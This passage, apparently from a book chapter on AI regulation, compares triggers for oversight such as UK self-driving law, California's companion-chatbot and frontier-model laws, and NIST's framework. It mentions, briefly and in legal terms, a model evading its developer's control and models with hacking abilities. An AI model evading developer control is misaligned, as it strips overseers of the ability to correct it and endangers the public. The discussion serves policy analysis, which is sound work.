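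The Act divides responsibility along the same boundary. While an authorised feature is driving, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives. Responsibility moves to a government-approved company called the authorised self-driving entity. When the car approaches the edge of its authorised conditions, it can signal the person to take over, but it must give them enough time to do so, which Uber's test car in Tempe did not give its operator.

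The Act also restricts marketing that could make drivers think an unauthorised car drives itself. This addresses part of the problem the NTSB found with Tesla's Autopilot, where drivers trusted the car in conditions it was not built for. Independent inspectors will investigate accidents to reduce risk rather than assign blame.

Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but most of it depends on later regulations. As of June 2025, the government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027, with small commercial pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026. There is therefore no accident record by which to judge the Act.

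The United Nations forum that writes vehicle rules for much of the world started with a narrower rule. Its Regulation 157, from 2021, covers cars that keep their lane automatically on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The first version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. A broader regulation on automated driving would let manufacturers state their own operating conditions and support them with a safety case, an audit of their safety management, and tests on tracks and roads. Manufacturers would also have to monitor their vehicles in service. A working party completed the draft in January 2026 for the forum to vote on in June, and the regulation is expected to take effect in 2027.

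The older approach is easier to enforce because an inspector can see whether a road has a barrier. The newer one suits city driving, which nobody can describe with a few road features, but it relies on the manufacturer to find the dangerous scenarios. Cruise's engineers would have had to identify a person under the car as a relevant condition before an auditor could ask about it.

A regulator that authorises a system can later withdraw the authorisation. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, 22 days after the crash in San Francisco. The suspension took the driverless cars off the road quickly, but only after a woman had been hurt.

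### Chatbots that keep people company

The danger of a companion chatbot often depends on the state of the person using it. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Its exclusions include customer service bots and voice assistants that don't sustain a relationship.

The duties depend on what is happening to the user:

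| Situation | What the operator must do |
|---|---|
| The user could reasonably mistake the chatbot for a person | Tell them clearly that it is an AI |
| The user expresses suicidal thoughts | Refer them to a crisis service, under a published protocol that also prevents the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content |
| The operator knows the user is a minor | Remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexual content |

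This is close to the rule a safety engineer would write, because it pairs an output with a condition that makes it dangerous. But the condition is hard to detect. A person in despair may never mention suicide, and the duties to minors apply only when the operator knows the user's age. A company could avoid those duties by choosing not to learn users' ages, although other laws may push it to check.

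People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation without waiting for a regulator to act. There is little evidence yet on whether the law reduces harm. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That number will be hard to interpret, because it would rise if more users were in distress, if detection improved or if the company gained customers. A study that followed people after a referral would be more informative.

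### Mapping the context

Organisations can also examine context when no law requires it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance. Its four functions are to set up responsibilities ("Govern"), establish the context ("Map"), assess the risks ("Measure") and deal with them ("Manage").

The Map function has five parts. An organisation:

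1. documents the intended purpose, the expected users, the setting, and the laws and norms that apply there;
2. classifies the system by its task and method, and records the limits of what it knows;
3. compares expected benefits and costs, and defines how people will oversee the system;
4. examines the risks of every component, including software and data from other companies;
5. estimates how likely and how large the effects on people and society would be.

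The organisation should then have enough information to decide whether to build or use the system. For example, a hospital that mapped a sepsis predictor would have to record whether its doctors may ignore an alert. Rismani and colleagues found that this can change the predictor's whole role. The framework does not specify how to find the dangerous contexts, so it works better alongside a method such as STPA than in place of one.

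Version 1.0 is still voluntary at the federal level, but some state laws have given it legal weight. In Texas, a company can use its adherence to NIST's companion guidance on generative AI as part of a defence. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. That would narrow the list of harms the framework prompts people to consider, but it would not change the basic procedure of Map.

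The UK based its national AI policy on context. Its March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, proposed to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology. In its example, a chatbot that handles customer requests for a clothing shop should not face the same rules as a similar one that helps diagnose patients. Existing regulators would apply five principles in their own fields, with no new law or regulator. The principles were safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest a decision.

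A medicines regulator knows more about hospitals than a general AI authority would. But people get little protection from a use that no regulator covers. Hiring software, for instance, may concern the data protection and equality regulators, but neither supervises recruitment as such. The principles also created no new powers or legal duties. The government asked the main regulators to publish their plans by the end of April 2024, and many did, which is evidence of activity but doesn't show that anyone avoided harm.

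The policy still describes Britain's general approach. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised legislation for developers of the most powerful models. This would have added capability as a trigger for regulation, but the government had not introduced such a bill by the end of 2025.

### Rules for the largest models

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the EU's. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

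A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks, and a violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

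SB 53 also has a contextual element, since it excludes risks from information that is already publicly available in substantially similar form. This is a version of Narayanan and Kapoor's marginal risk. But the law mainly requires disclosure, and California cannot use it to stop a release just because a test went badly.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to have stronger powers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the laboratories. He opposes a general pause, but under his proposal the government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

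Some of this addresses a weakness of compute thresholds. A threshold that GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both exceeded would not reveal the gap in hacking ability that the UK AI Security Institute found between them. Evaluators inside a laboratory could also find a dangerous ability before release and examine models that the company uses only internally, which a rule that applies only after public release would miss.

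Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". This means that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, often at the expense of smaller rivals. The concern is reasonable. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.2 per cent of it, while one with revenue of $100 million spends 20 per cent. Established companies would also have more influence over what counts as a dangerous result.

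Whether the proposals deserve the label depends on their details. A revenue threshold like California's would spare most small companies, and government testers with their own budget would be harder to capture than consultants paid by the laboratories. The power to block training is more worrying, because a mistaken or biased decision could keep a competitor out of the market. Amodei's commercial interest is a good reason to examine who would write the tests, but it doesn't invalidate the hacking results.

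State AI laws may not last. A December 2025 executive order directed the US Justice Department to challenge them in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but companies may hesitate to invest in complying with a law they expect a court or Congress to overturn.

### Who knows, and when

Each trigger puts the regulator at a different distance from the harm.

| Trigger | Who holds the information | When the regulator can act | What may slip through |
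|---|---|---|---|
| **Intended use** (FDA) | The maker knows what it promotes, and clinicians know how they use it | Before sale, if the software is a device | Popular uses the maker does not promote |
| **Staged permission** (Utah) | The company and its reviewing physicians | Before launch and at each stage | Rare errors, and patients who give wrong answers |
| **Place and conditions** (UK vehicles) | The manufacturer, with evidence from the road | Before authorisation, and by withdrawing it | Dangerous situations inside the authorised conditions |
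| **User's situation** (SB 243) | The user, and the operator if it detects the signs | Mostly after a violation | Distress that nobody mentions |
| **Existing field** (UK policy) | The regulator of that field | When its existing powers allow | Uses between or outside regulators' fields |
| **Scale** (SB 53) | The developer | From training onwards, but mainly through disclosure | Harm from smaller models, and ordinary harm to individuals |

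The diet plan for Aisha, the invented 17-year-old recovering from anorexia, would probably escape all of these rules. A general chatbot is unlikely to count as a medical device if its maker does not promote it for treating illness. SB 243 might apply if the chatbot also served as a companion, but the break reminders it requires would not correct a calorie target, and it is doubtful whether advice on eating less counts as self-harm content. No British regulator clearly supervises general advice from a chatbot, and one relapse is far below SB 53's threshold of 50 serious injuries.

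Ordinary product liability law might still help her family afterwards, but to prevent the harm, a regulator would need evidence about what happens to many users like her. The chatbot's developer holds most of the relevant conversations. Utah requires the companies in its pilot to send monthly safety reports and lets outside auditors examine records with patients' names removed. A similar duty for chatbots that give health advice to millions of people would raise harder privacy questions, but it would let a regulator look for patterns across conversations.
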